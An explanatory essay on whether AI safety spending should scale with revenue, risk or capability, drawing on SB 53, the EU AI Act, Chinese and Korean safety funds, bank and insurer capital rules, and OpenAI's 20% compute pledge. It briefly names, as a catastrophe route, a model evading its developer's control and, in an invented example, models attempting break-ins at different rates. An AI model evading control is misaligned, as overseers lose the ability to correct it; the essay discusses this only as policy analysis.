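# Should AI safety investment scale with revenue, risk or capability?

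## What a proportionality rule measures and what it sizes

Companies that build advanced AI systems use some of their resources to reduce the harm those systems might cause. They test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, watch how customers use them and sometimes delay a release. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power, capital or time a company gives up for this work. Some governments now require part of this work, and some companies have voluntarily pledged to do part of it. Both have to decide how much is enough for a given company, which means choosing something to measure. The main candidates are the company's revenue, the risk its systems create and the capability of its models.

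A rule that makes this choice is a proportionality rule. (EU courts also use "proportionality" for a different test, whether a public measure goes further than its aim requires.) The principle has wide support. In 2023, the United States and 29 other governments signed a declaration in favour of a proportionate approach to AI, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor convened. The dispute is over what the obligations should be proportionate to. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, he asked whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025).

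### The four parts

The scaling basis is the quantity a rule measures. The trigger is the value of that quantity at which an obligation begins. The dose is how much safety the company must then provide, and the penalty is what it faces for falling short. Much of the policy debate concerns only triggers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. That threshold does not determine how many records a larger business must keep.

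One law can tie these parts to different quantities, and the EU's AI Act uses three. The trigger for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as it stood in July 2026, those duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The dose depends on risk. *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, and *Article 56* calls for codes of practice whose measures are "proportionate to the risks", judged by severity and probability. The penalty depends on revenue, as *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

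It is easy to confuse the measure that decides whether a rule applies with the measure of what the rule then requires. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (March 2025), addressed to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, complained that a draft code of practice had confused the capability test that brings a model under the rules with the risks its developer must then address. On the signatories' reading, once a model passes the capability test, its systemic risks are in scope without further filtering by severity.

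California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses both training compute and revenue to determine which developers have the full set of duties. They apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law sets no level of spending or staffing, though the legislature declared that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.0025% for one with $40 billion in revenue.

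Outside AI, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to take measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks" they have identified, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue.

### Revenue, profit, research budget and computing power

Revenue is what customers pay a company in a year, before any costs. Accountants already audit it, and it gives some idea of what a company can afford, but it contains no information about the company's models. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company-level measures because small firms can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a large firm in another industry may cross the threshold when it is only trying out AI. Revenue rules also lag behind a company's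 growth. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding year, a company that grows from $300 million to $3 billion becomes a "large" developer only in the year after.

Profit is revenue minus costs, so a company can have high revenue and still make a loss. This affects the DSA's supervisory fee, which is capped by profit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among the platforms according to their numbers of users. It then caps each company's fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit and charges the excess to companies still below their own caps. Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that, under that year's preliminary calculation, Amazon was set to pay nothing towards a bill of €45.2 million because it made a loss in 2022, despite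 revenue of $514 billion. Alphabet and Meta together would pay about €31 million. Companies have since challenged the fees in court. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) reports that the court struck down the decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven cases still open over the fees, which came to €54.8 million in 2025.

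A research budget is different again, since investors can pay for years of research at a company that sells nothing. Computing power can mean at least two things. AI laws usually count the operations used to train one model, while a company's total computing power also includes the machines that answer customers' requests, often a large part of the whole. If a company reserves a fixed percentage for safety, the amount depends on which total the percentage applies to. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. A pledge of 20% is 20 units if it applies to all computing power and 8 if it applies only to research.

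*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules should apply to companies rather than models, because any definition of the models to be regulated soon goes out of date. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is soon ordinary, and developers now add a good deal of ability through further training after the initial run. This argument is compatible with the warning from Bommasani and colleagues, who object to company measures that ignore the AI business, such as head count. A law could regulate companies while measuring only what they spend on AI research.

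### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. Propensity is what the model tends to do in actual use, including things nobody asked for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The AI Act's definition, in the text at SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, is nearly identical. Multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity gives the expected loss.

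SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe shows why capability cannot stand in for risk. One route is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, which requires a capable model, a person who wants the weapon, and safeguards that fail to stop them. Another is a model evading its developer's control, which requires both the capability to do so and a tendency to try.

In an invented example, two models are equally able to break into computer systems, and each performs 1,000 tasks a year in which a break-in would do $10 million of damage. The first model attempts a break-in on one in 10,000 of these tasks, and the second on one in a million. The expected loss is $1 million a year for the first model and $10,000 for the second, although they would score the same on any test of capability. If the first model's developer adds monitoring that stops nine attempts in ten, the residual risk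 (what remains after safeguards) falls to $100,000 a year, while the model's capability and propensity stay the same.

A capability basis leaves out who has access to a model, what they want, how the model tends to behave and how good the safeguards are. A risk basis is attractive because it includes all of these, but somebody has to estimate the risk. In US aviation, the regulator's limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to base decisions on in this way, and they worry that a limit on estimated risk would reward artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then acting mainly on capability. A risk basis also leaves out whether the company can pay for the precautions, even when the expected loss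 is large.

The candidates also differ in when they become known. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, can test capability only once the model exists, and learns its effect on the public only after release. It is therefore hard to base a duty about choosing training data on a capability test that comes months later. Lawmakers use compute thresholds as a proxy for capability largely because compute is known early, but the proxy is imprecise. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, and developers increasingly use computation while a model is answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Outsiders also need some way to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York rule on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread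 "null compliance". From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with a preference for tests that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that others can verify.

### The shape of the rule

Once lawmakers have chosen a basis, a function S = f(x) converts its value, x, into the safety investment the company owes, S. In the table, x is annual revenue in billions of dollars and S is in millions of dollars a year, with the share of revenue in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

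| Shape | Rule | x = 1 | x = 4 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | S = 20 | 20 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.125%) |
| Stepped | S = 0 below x = 3, then 100 | 0 (0%) | 100 (2.5%) | 100 (0.625%) |
| Falling share | S = 20x^0.5 | 20 (2%) | 40 (1%) | 80 (0.5%) |
| Linear | S = 20x | 20 (2%) | 80 (2%) | 320 (2%) |
| Rising share | S = 20x^1.5 | 20 (2%) | 160 (4%) | 1,280 (8%) |

All of these rules except the stepped one use the formula S = 20x^a, with different values of the exponent a. The exponent is roughly the percentage by which the obligation grows when x grows by one percent. It is 0 for the flat rule and 1 for the linear (fixed-share) rule. The four rules set the same obligation for the smallest company, but their obligations for the largest differ by a factor of 64.

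Under the stepped rule, a company with revenue of $2.99 billion owes nothing, but another $10 million in sales creates a $100 million obligation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions critics who fear this effect in SB 53, where a firm might train a model with just under 10^26 operations or arrange its business to stay below $500 million in revenue. Thresholds can also be bargained over. The bill's revenue threshold was $100 million until legislators raised it to address opposition concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 reduces the jump somewhat by having two steps, so a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

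Real rules often combine shapes. The AI Act's maximum fine is flat at €15 million up to a turnover of €500 million, then rises linearly at 3% of total turnover.

Some bases work only with certain shapes of rule. A rule can set safety spending at two percent of revenue because revenue is measured in dollars. Capability has no such unit. Test scores can rank models, but a model with double the score isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so capability is better suited to a rule with steps. Expected loss in dollars would work with any shape in the table if anyone could measure it well.

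### Why catastrophic risk is a hard case

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Motor insurers can set premiums using a very large number of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the probability of ten years without one is about 99.0%, compared with 99.9% if the yearly chance is one in 10,000. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely helps distinguish the two risks, although a linear rule based on expected loss would require ten times as much safety investment in the first case.

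Most of the loss from a disaster would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, and the loss could exceed everything the company has. If a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss to the world is $100 million a year. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year, a twentieth of the total. A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, so its past spending is a poor guide to what it ought to spend.

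### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies pull apart quantities that real companies tend to combine.

Developer A has revenue of $40 billion a year. Its model is one generation behind the frontier, and a great many people use it.

Developer B has no revenue. It has a research budget of $3 billion and the strongest model in existence, which only its own staff use.

Developer C has revenue of $300 million. It releases models close to the frontier and lets anyone download their weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. People can then run and alter the models on their own machines, and C cannot recall the downloaded copies.

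From these facts, we know each developer's revenue and roughly how their models rank in capability. We can't infer the risk of A, B or C without also knowing how the models tend to behave, how good the safeguards are and what the users want.

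## Safety budgets set as a share of revenue in other industries

A regulator could read the revenue of all three invented developers from their audited accounts, and this is much of the appeal of using revenue as a rough guide to what a company can pay. A revenue rule also doesn't require anyone to forecast a disaster, which is an advantage if estimates of AI risk are as unreliable as Koessler and colleagues think. For some harms, revenue is also a fair guide to exposure, since a company with more paying customers probably has more people misusing its product.

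A revenue rule also applies to every competitor at once. Suppose two rivals each have revenue of $1 billion and profit of $100 million before any safety spending. If one spends $30 million on safety and the other spends nothing, the first earns 30% less profit than its rival. A rule that makes both spend 3% of revenue removes that disadvantage. It also helps each company's safety staff, who no longer have to compete for their whole budget every year with teams that bring in money.

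Governments have tried rules of this kind on chemical plants, building sites, banks and insurers. Those industries have many past accidents and losses to learn from, so conditions there are fairly favorable for testing the idea.

### China's work-safety funds

China's Work Safety Law requires businesses in certain industries to set money aside for safety and spend it, as *《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》解读*, a commentary on the rules, explains. The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Emergency Management set the rates in *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (2022), which covers mining, construction, transport, metals, machinery, fireworks, weapons and electricity, among other industries. The company keeps the money and records it as a cost, but may spend it only on safety, such as protective equipment, hazard monitoring, emergency drills or liability insurance.

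Companies that produce or store hazardous goods pay according to the previous year's revenue. The rate falls by bracket, and each rate applies only to the revenue inside its bracket, as with income tax. A firm with revenue of 2 billion yuan owes 9.425 million yuan:

| Part of last year's revenue | Rate | Amount owed (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million yuan | 4.5% | 0.450 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.25% | 2.025 |
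| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.55% | 4.950 |
| Above 1 billion | 0.2% | 2.000 |
| Whole 2 billion | 0.47% on average | 9.425 |

*安全生产费用财务管理办法* (2023), a listed Chinese company's internal policy, applies the same brackets to the company's lithium-salt business and has the company set the money aside in equal monthly instalments.

Under this rule, the required share falls as revenue rises. A firm with revenue of 10 million yuan owes 4.5% of it, and one with 20 billion owes about 0.23%. Doubling revenue from 1 billion to 2 billion yuan raises the obligation by only 27%. The share may fall because some safety costs are largely fixed. A plant needs a fire-fighting system and an emergency plan however much it sells.

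The rates also differ greatly between industries. With the same revenue of 2 billion yuan, a fireworks maker owes 50.2 million yuan and a machinery maker 4.61 million. So these rules contain an estimate of risk, but officials make it once for a whole industry, so a careful fireworks maker owes as much as a careless one with the same revenue.

For coal mines, the measures base the safety budget on output and hazard instead of revenue. Operators set aside 50 yuan per tonne for mines prone to rock bursts or sudden outbursts of gas, 30 yuan for mines with certain other serious hazards, such as high gas levels or coal that easily catches fire, 15 yuan for other underground mines and 5 yuan for open pits. If several rates apply, the operator uses the highest. Two mines that each produce a million tonnes can therefore require budgets of 50 million and 5 million yuan, whatever their coal sells for.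 The Chinese government seems to prefer hazard and output to revenue as a basis for safety budgets where inspectors can grade a site's hazard and its output can be weighed.

The argument about competitors is clearest in the construction rules. Builders set aside a share of the construction cost for safety, from 1.5% for roads and ports to 3.5% for mines. They must list this sum separately in their bids and may not reduce it to underbid a rival. The client must pay at least half of it within a month of the start of work and gets back whatever is unspent at the end, so the builder can't profit by spending less on safety.

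Revenue turned out to be an awkward measure of ability to pay, because some contractors and hauliers pass most of what they receive on to suppliers. If bought-in materials and services exceed 85% of what such a company receives from customers, it may subtract them before calculating its safety fund. A haulier that receives 100 million yuan and pays 90 million to subcontractors can then base its fund on the remaining 10 million.

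Under the measures, a company that spends less than 60% of the amount set aside for the year must also disclose this and send the authorities a written explanation that its board or shareholders have reviewed. Once the unspent balance reaches three times the previous year's amount, the company stops adding to the fund until the balance falls. This pause suggests that officials expect the formula to set aside more than some companies can usefully spend. Companies may not use the fund for employees' wages, though they may use it to reward workers who report hazards. An AI law could not sensibly exclude wages, since much of the cost of AI safety work is researchers' pay.

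Good evidence that these funds reduce accidents is hard to find. Under the Ministry of Finance measures, local authorities must compile regular statistics on how much companies set aside and spend, but these statistics don't cover accidents, and no company's rate depends on its accident record. Even a fall in accidents would show that the funds work only if researchers could separate their effect from that of inspections, better machinery and the closure of dangerous sites.

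### South Korea's building sites and banks

South Korea has required builders to budget for safety since 1988. *건설업 산업안전보건관리비의 현황 및 문제점 분석* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2010) describes the rule at the time. The government sorted projects into five types of work and three sizes, and set a percentage for each combination. The paper reports complaints that one category could contain very different kinds of work, and that the size boundaries had not changed since 1988 despite considerable economic growth. The rule also listed what builders could buy. Builders hesitated to spend the money on anything unlisted, even when it clearly served safety, and kept writing to the authorities to ask whether they could.

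A percentage of the contract price also doesn't account for how long a project takes. Suppose two contracts are each worth 10 billion won and the rate is 2%, so each site gets 200 million won for safety. If one project lasts 10 months and the other 40, the first has 20 million won a month and the second has 5 million, although both need a safety manager every month. Kwon, in *중대형 건설현장 산업안전보건관리비 운영현황 및 개정 계상기준 적정성 검토연구*, found this pattern in data from 144 sites of the Korea Land and Housing Corporation, where Kwon works. Civil engineering projects, which tended to be cheaper and slower than buildings, consistently had less money per month. Kwon estimated that the higher rates of 2024 and 2025 would help, especially in civil engineering, but that some projects would still fall short because the formula leaves out time. Park, Kim and Cheon (2025), in *국내 대규모 건설 프로젝트 산업안전보건관리비*, likewise found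 a gap between the fixed rates and actual conditions on large projects.

Korean researchers have been more willing than most to credit the budgets with results. Jeong, Lee and Kim, in *산업안전보건관리비가 건설재해예방에 미치는 영향*, concluded from existing statistics that the safety cost had contributed significantly to lower injury rates. But the rule covered every builder, so it is difficult to say what would have happened without it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *건설업 산업안전보건관리비 계상 방법 실태 조사 연구*, make a weaker argument. They take the government's 22 revisions of the rule as a sign that it works, though the revisions could equally be a sign that it repeatedly had problems.

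Korea's "5-5-7" rule applied the same idea to computer security at financial companies. Regulators introduced it in 2011 after cyberattacks, including one that brought down the network of Nonghyup, a large bank. IT staff had to be at least 5% of all employees, security staff at least 5% of IT staff, and security spending at least 7% of the IT budget. A bank with 10,000 employees therefore needed 500 IT staff, but only 25 of them had to work on security. Because the spending minimum was a share of the IT budget, a bank that cut its IT budget also lowered the amount it had to spend on security.

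Regulators later let the rule lapse, and it is unclear whether it prevented any breaches. Their thinking has since moved away from fixed rules in general. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Proposes Revision to Supervisory Regulation on Electronic Financial Services* (2024) repeats the criticism that rules little changed since 2006 had made it hard to respond to new threats and encouraged companies to respond passively. It proposed principles that give companies more discretion. Korea has also raised its penalties, and from September 2026 the worst data breaches can bring a fine of up to 10% of turnover, according to Hwawoo's *기타정책동향*.

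### Fifteen percent of a bank's income

Bank regulators have used a fixed share of income to set capital requirements for one type of risk. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of loss-absorbing funds a bank must hold. The bank doesn't spend this money on prevention, but the regulator still has to decide how much is enough.

That type is operational risk, which includes fraud, human error and failed computer systems. The term became popular after 1995, when a trader at Barings bank hid bets that bankrupted it, according to Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, offered banks three ways to calculate the requirement. The simplest was the Basic Indicator Approach:

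K = 0.15 × (average gross income over the last three years)

Gross income here means roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before staff and other running costs. A second method divided the bank into eight lines of business and applied rates between 12% and 18%.

The formula's main defect is that it can lower a bank's capital requirement after a bad year. A hypothetical bank with gross income of €8 billion, €10 billion and €12 billion in three successive years has an average of €10 billion and a requirement of €1.5 billion. The next year, a rogue trader causes a large loss and income falls to €5 billion. The three-year average of €10 billion, €12 billion and €5 billion is €9 billion, so the requirement falls to €1.35 billion. The bank may now hold €150 million less against the next failure, even though it has just learned that its controls are worse than it thought.

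A fall in income can raise the requirement if it takes gross income below zero. Under the rule, as reproduced by Better Regulation, banks exclude any year in which gross income is zero or negative and average the remaining years. If the invented bank's income falls to €100 million, its requirement is €1.105 billion. If it falls to minus €100 million, that year is excluded, the average rises to €11 billion and the requirement is €1.65 billion. A supervisor could step in if negative income distorted the result.

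The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that wrote the rule, proposed to replace it in 2014. Its main evidence came from the financial crisis. Operational losses had become more frequent and more severe, yet capital requirements had "remained stable or even fallen", as quoted by Peters and colleagues. The Committee concluded that the simple methods misestimated the capital that a wide range of banks needed. KPMG's *BCBS Issues Consultative Document on Revising the Operational Risk Simpler Approaches* (2014) adds that the Committee rejected the formula's assumption that operational risk grows in direct proportion to revenue. The Committee also objected that net trading losses reduced the requirement. Peters and colleagues complain that nobody had recalibrated the percentages since 2004.

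The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposed a new measure, the Business Indicator, which also draws on the income statement, including interest, fees and trading results. It counts a trading loss as a positive number, so a large loss raises the capital requirement. The Committee had found that a bank's size was a significant driver of risk but its mix of business lines was not, so it proposed rates that rose with size, from 10% on the first €100 million of the indicator to 30% on anything above €30 billion. In KPMG's worked examples, a bank with an indicator of €80 million would hold capital equal to 10% of it, and a bank with an indicator of €20 billion would hold 21%.

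China's rates fall as a company grows, while the Basel Committee's proposed rates rise. Both could be right, because the Chinese rates determine spending on prevention, where a large plant can spread its fixed costs over more sales. The Basel rates determine how much money must be available to cover losses, and the Committee had data from many banks showing that this need grows faster than a bank's size. Anyone who writes a revenue rule for AI companies will also have to decide whether rates should rise or fall with size, without comparable data on what prevention costs or how losses grow.

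### Premiums, claims and failing insurers

European insurers were subject to a similar rule, later known as Solvency I. Legislators required each insurer to hold a solvency margin, an amount of capital set as a proportion of simple quantities such as premiums, claims or reserves. *Why and how to reform the solvency requirements for European insurers* describes it as the minimum capital thought necessary for unforeseen risks. Premiums are an insurer's revenue, and they can fall when risk does not. If an insurer cuts its prices by 20% and sells the same policies to the same people, its premium income falls by 20% but it faces the same claims. Under a rule based only on premiums, it would need less capital even though it had become more likely to run out of money. A measure based on claims corrects this only after the claims arrive.

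The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report Solvency II* (2007) argued for replacing the margin because its calculation omitted or poorly reflected some important risks, including the risk that an insurer's investments lose value. The calculation also gave insurers little credit for reducing risk through reinsurance, and so little reason to improve. An earlier study of insurers that failed or nearly failed between 1996 and 2001 found that the main causes were poor management and bad decisions about risk, rather than too little capital as such.

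In a 2005 survey, EU insurance supervisors looked at failed insurers and near misses. In more than 75% of the cases, the insurer had reported more than 100% of the required margin up to a year before the failure, and in 20% it had reported more than twice the requirement. The survey covered only insurers that got into trouble, so it can't show how many others the margin protected, but it does show that the ratio gave no warning in most of these cases. Solvency II, which replaced the earlier rules, ties capital to each insurer's own risks. The European Commission (2007) planned for well-managed insurers to hold less capital than before and riskier ones to hold more.

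### A crude floor or an unenforced ideal

Defenders of revenue rules can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a crude minimum regulators can enforce does more good than a precise standard they can't. Their best evidence comes from banking, because regulators there have tried both.

Basel II's third method let banks calculate operational risk with their own statistical models. A bank had to hold enough capital to cover a year of losses so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) reported that these models were complex, that banks built them too differently for the results to be compared, and that this had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The Basel framework in force since January 2023 replaces the models with a standard formula that starts from the Business Indicator, an income-based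 measure, and can adjust the result for past losses. Under that framework, a bank without five years of good loss data normally uses the income-based part alone. AI companies have no history of catastrophic losses, so a rule built on this pattern would set their obligations by income alone.

Peters and colleagues think the Committee should have kept banks' own models and standardised how banks build them. They simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose size and underlying risk never changed, and found that under the formula the Committee proposed in 2016, a few large losses could more than double a bank's capital requirement from one year to the next. GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk* argues instead that regulators who want more capital should simply ask for it, since trying to measure what nobody can measure "gives a false impression of safety". GlobalCapital's position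 seems stronger for catastrophic AI risk, because banks had thousands of ordinary losses to put into their models and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

However, a minimum can easily become the amount that everybody spends. The Korean financial regulator's concern about passive responses is a version of this problem, as are the insurers that passed the solvency test and failed within a year. The Chinese funds have some protection against it because mines must also meet separate safety standards, and one that has set aside the right amount can still fail an inspection. Companies must also prioritise spending that meets those standards or fixes faults that inspectors have found. AI has far fewer such technical standards, so a company that had spent its percentage would face less pressure to show that the money had achieved anything.

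A minimum rate also has no effect on a developer with no revenue. If China's brackets for hazardous goods applied to the three invented developers, at seven yuan to the dollar, Developer A would owe about $81 million a year on revenue of $40 billion, and Developer C would owe about $1.4 million on $300 million. Developer B, which has the strongest model in existence but no revenue, would owe nothing. For new businesses, the Chinese measures use the current year's revenue instead of last year's, but B has none in either year. If the rates were ten times as high, A would owe about $810 million and B would still owe nothing.

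## Fixed shares of compute and research budgets at AI companies

Developer B has no revenue, but a rule based on research spending would still apply to it. A fifth of its $3 billion annual research budget would be $600 million for safety, and a third would be $1 billion. The best-known safety shares in AI are percentages of a research budget or of computing power (compute). The most famous is a promise by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and people still disagree about what it meant.

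### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve alignment for systems much smarter than humans within four years. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, it would devote to this problem a fifth (20%) of the compute it had "secured to date".

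The words "secured to date" exclude from the pledge any compute OpenAI secured after July 2023. Early accounts tended to drop this limit. The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The word "secured" is also vague. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, because some developers mostly rent. OpenAI's sentence also doesn't specify whether machines on order counted.

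The four years cause a further problem. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never told it how to calculate the amount. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, and count how many units the team would get in each year:

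| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the first reading, the team gets four times as much as under the other two. Under the last one, OpenAI could provide almost nothing until July 2026 and still meet its commitment.

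About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. The team drew on a company-wide budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more compute between revisions, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman came back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

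In 2026, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16*, gave a more precise figure. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

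Even the 1% to 2% figure depends on the total used, which seems to be OpenAI's compute at the time. That compute had grown since July 2023. If it was tripling every year, it was about 2.5 times as large after ten months, and 2% of the larger amount equals 5% of the original. So if the team was getting 2%, it might just have been on schedule under the 5% reading. That seems too generous to OpenAI, because a company following a schedule could have told the team what it was, and Murati's reported answer suggests there wasn't one.

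In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", that it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this company-wide reading. It called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". However, it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse, disinformation and bias, as additional. The letter's phrase "AI safety" is broad enough to include that work too. Because the four years end in July 2027, nobody outside OpenAI can yet prove that it has broken the pledge in its loosest form.

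A Chinese fireworks maker has much less freedom because the government defines its revenue base and holds it accountable if it spends too little. OpenAI's pledge had neither constraint, and the team had to compete for compute every quarter with teams that bring in money. OpenAI never really tried to provide a fixed share, so its failure is much better evidence against voluntary shares that don't define the total or the schedule than against fixed shares in general, where it is weak evidence.

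### Twenty percent of a total that triples

Suppose now that OpenAI had honoured the most demanding reading, 20% of its July 2023 compute in every year. If its total compute triples each year from 100 units, the team's share still shrinks quickly:

| Year starting in July | Total compute | 20% of the 2023 total | As a share of that year's total | 20% of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
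| 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% | 540 |

The team would get 80 of the 4,000 units OpenAI would use over the four years, or 2%. Under the 5% reading, it would get 0.5%. The pledge works as a flat rule, though it sounds like a linear one, because the denominator never changes.

The growth rate is realistic. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If it had reserved a fifth of its 2023 spending for safety and kept that amount fixed, the $87 million a year would be about 0.2% of what it now spends. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, though. If chips deliver more computation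 per dollar each year, compute has grown even faster than spending.

A company could fix this by pledging a share of its current compute. In the example, safety would then get 540 units in the fourth year, 27 times as much as in the first. A team of 25 people might struggle to use that much well, and Chinese rules let a company stop paying into an overfull safety fund for a similar reason. But a company worried about giving safety too much can openly set a lower percentage or a cap. Basing the pledge on compute at a fixed date also lowers the share as compute grows, but few readers of the announcement would notice.

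### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, researchers including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman released a paper proposing a share of money instead of compute. They wanted AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on the safety and ethical use of AI systems, Insurance Journal reported. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024.

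The one-third proposal and OpenAI's 20% pledge measure different things. "Safety and ethical use" could reasonably include work on bias or disinformation, which OpenAI had placed outside its pledge. A company could therefore get closer to a third than it would by counting only its work on catastrophic risk. But the research budget grows with the company, so the share doesn't shrink as OpenAI's does.

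Bengio argued that the investment was urgent because precautions were falling far behind AI's progress. This is a good argument for a large increase, but it supports a quarter or a half just as well as a third. A third makes more sense as a statement of priorities, since a company that budgets that share spends half as much on safety as on everything else.

For most companies that would be a very large change. A company that spends $5 million of a $100 million research budget on safety would have to move $28.3 million from other research to safety if its budget couldn't grow. To keep its other research at $95 million, it would have to raise safety spending to $47.5 million, more than nine times the present amount, and its whole budget to $142.5 million. Both routes satisfy the rule, but only the first slows the development of more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen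 and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing it directly, with audited disclosures of compute use and a 15% cap on capabilities research.

Total research spending is easier to verify than compute for companies listed on US stock exchanges, because they must publish audited accounts that include their total research and development expense. Anthropic had filed for a listing by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Under a one-third rule, auditors would already have checked a listed company's total research spending. However, accounting standards have no separate line for safety research, so the company would decide for itself what to count as safety spending.

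### Anthropic's six percent

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for the compute it had actually used. Its report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and such an agreement would need numbers that outsiders can check. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

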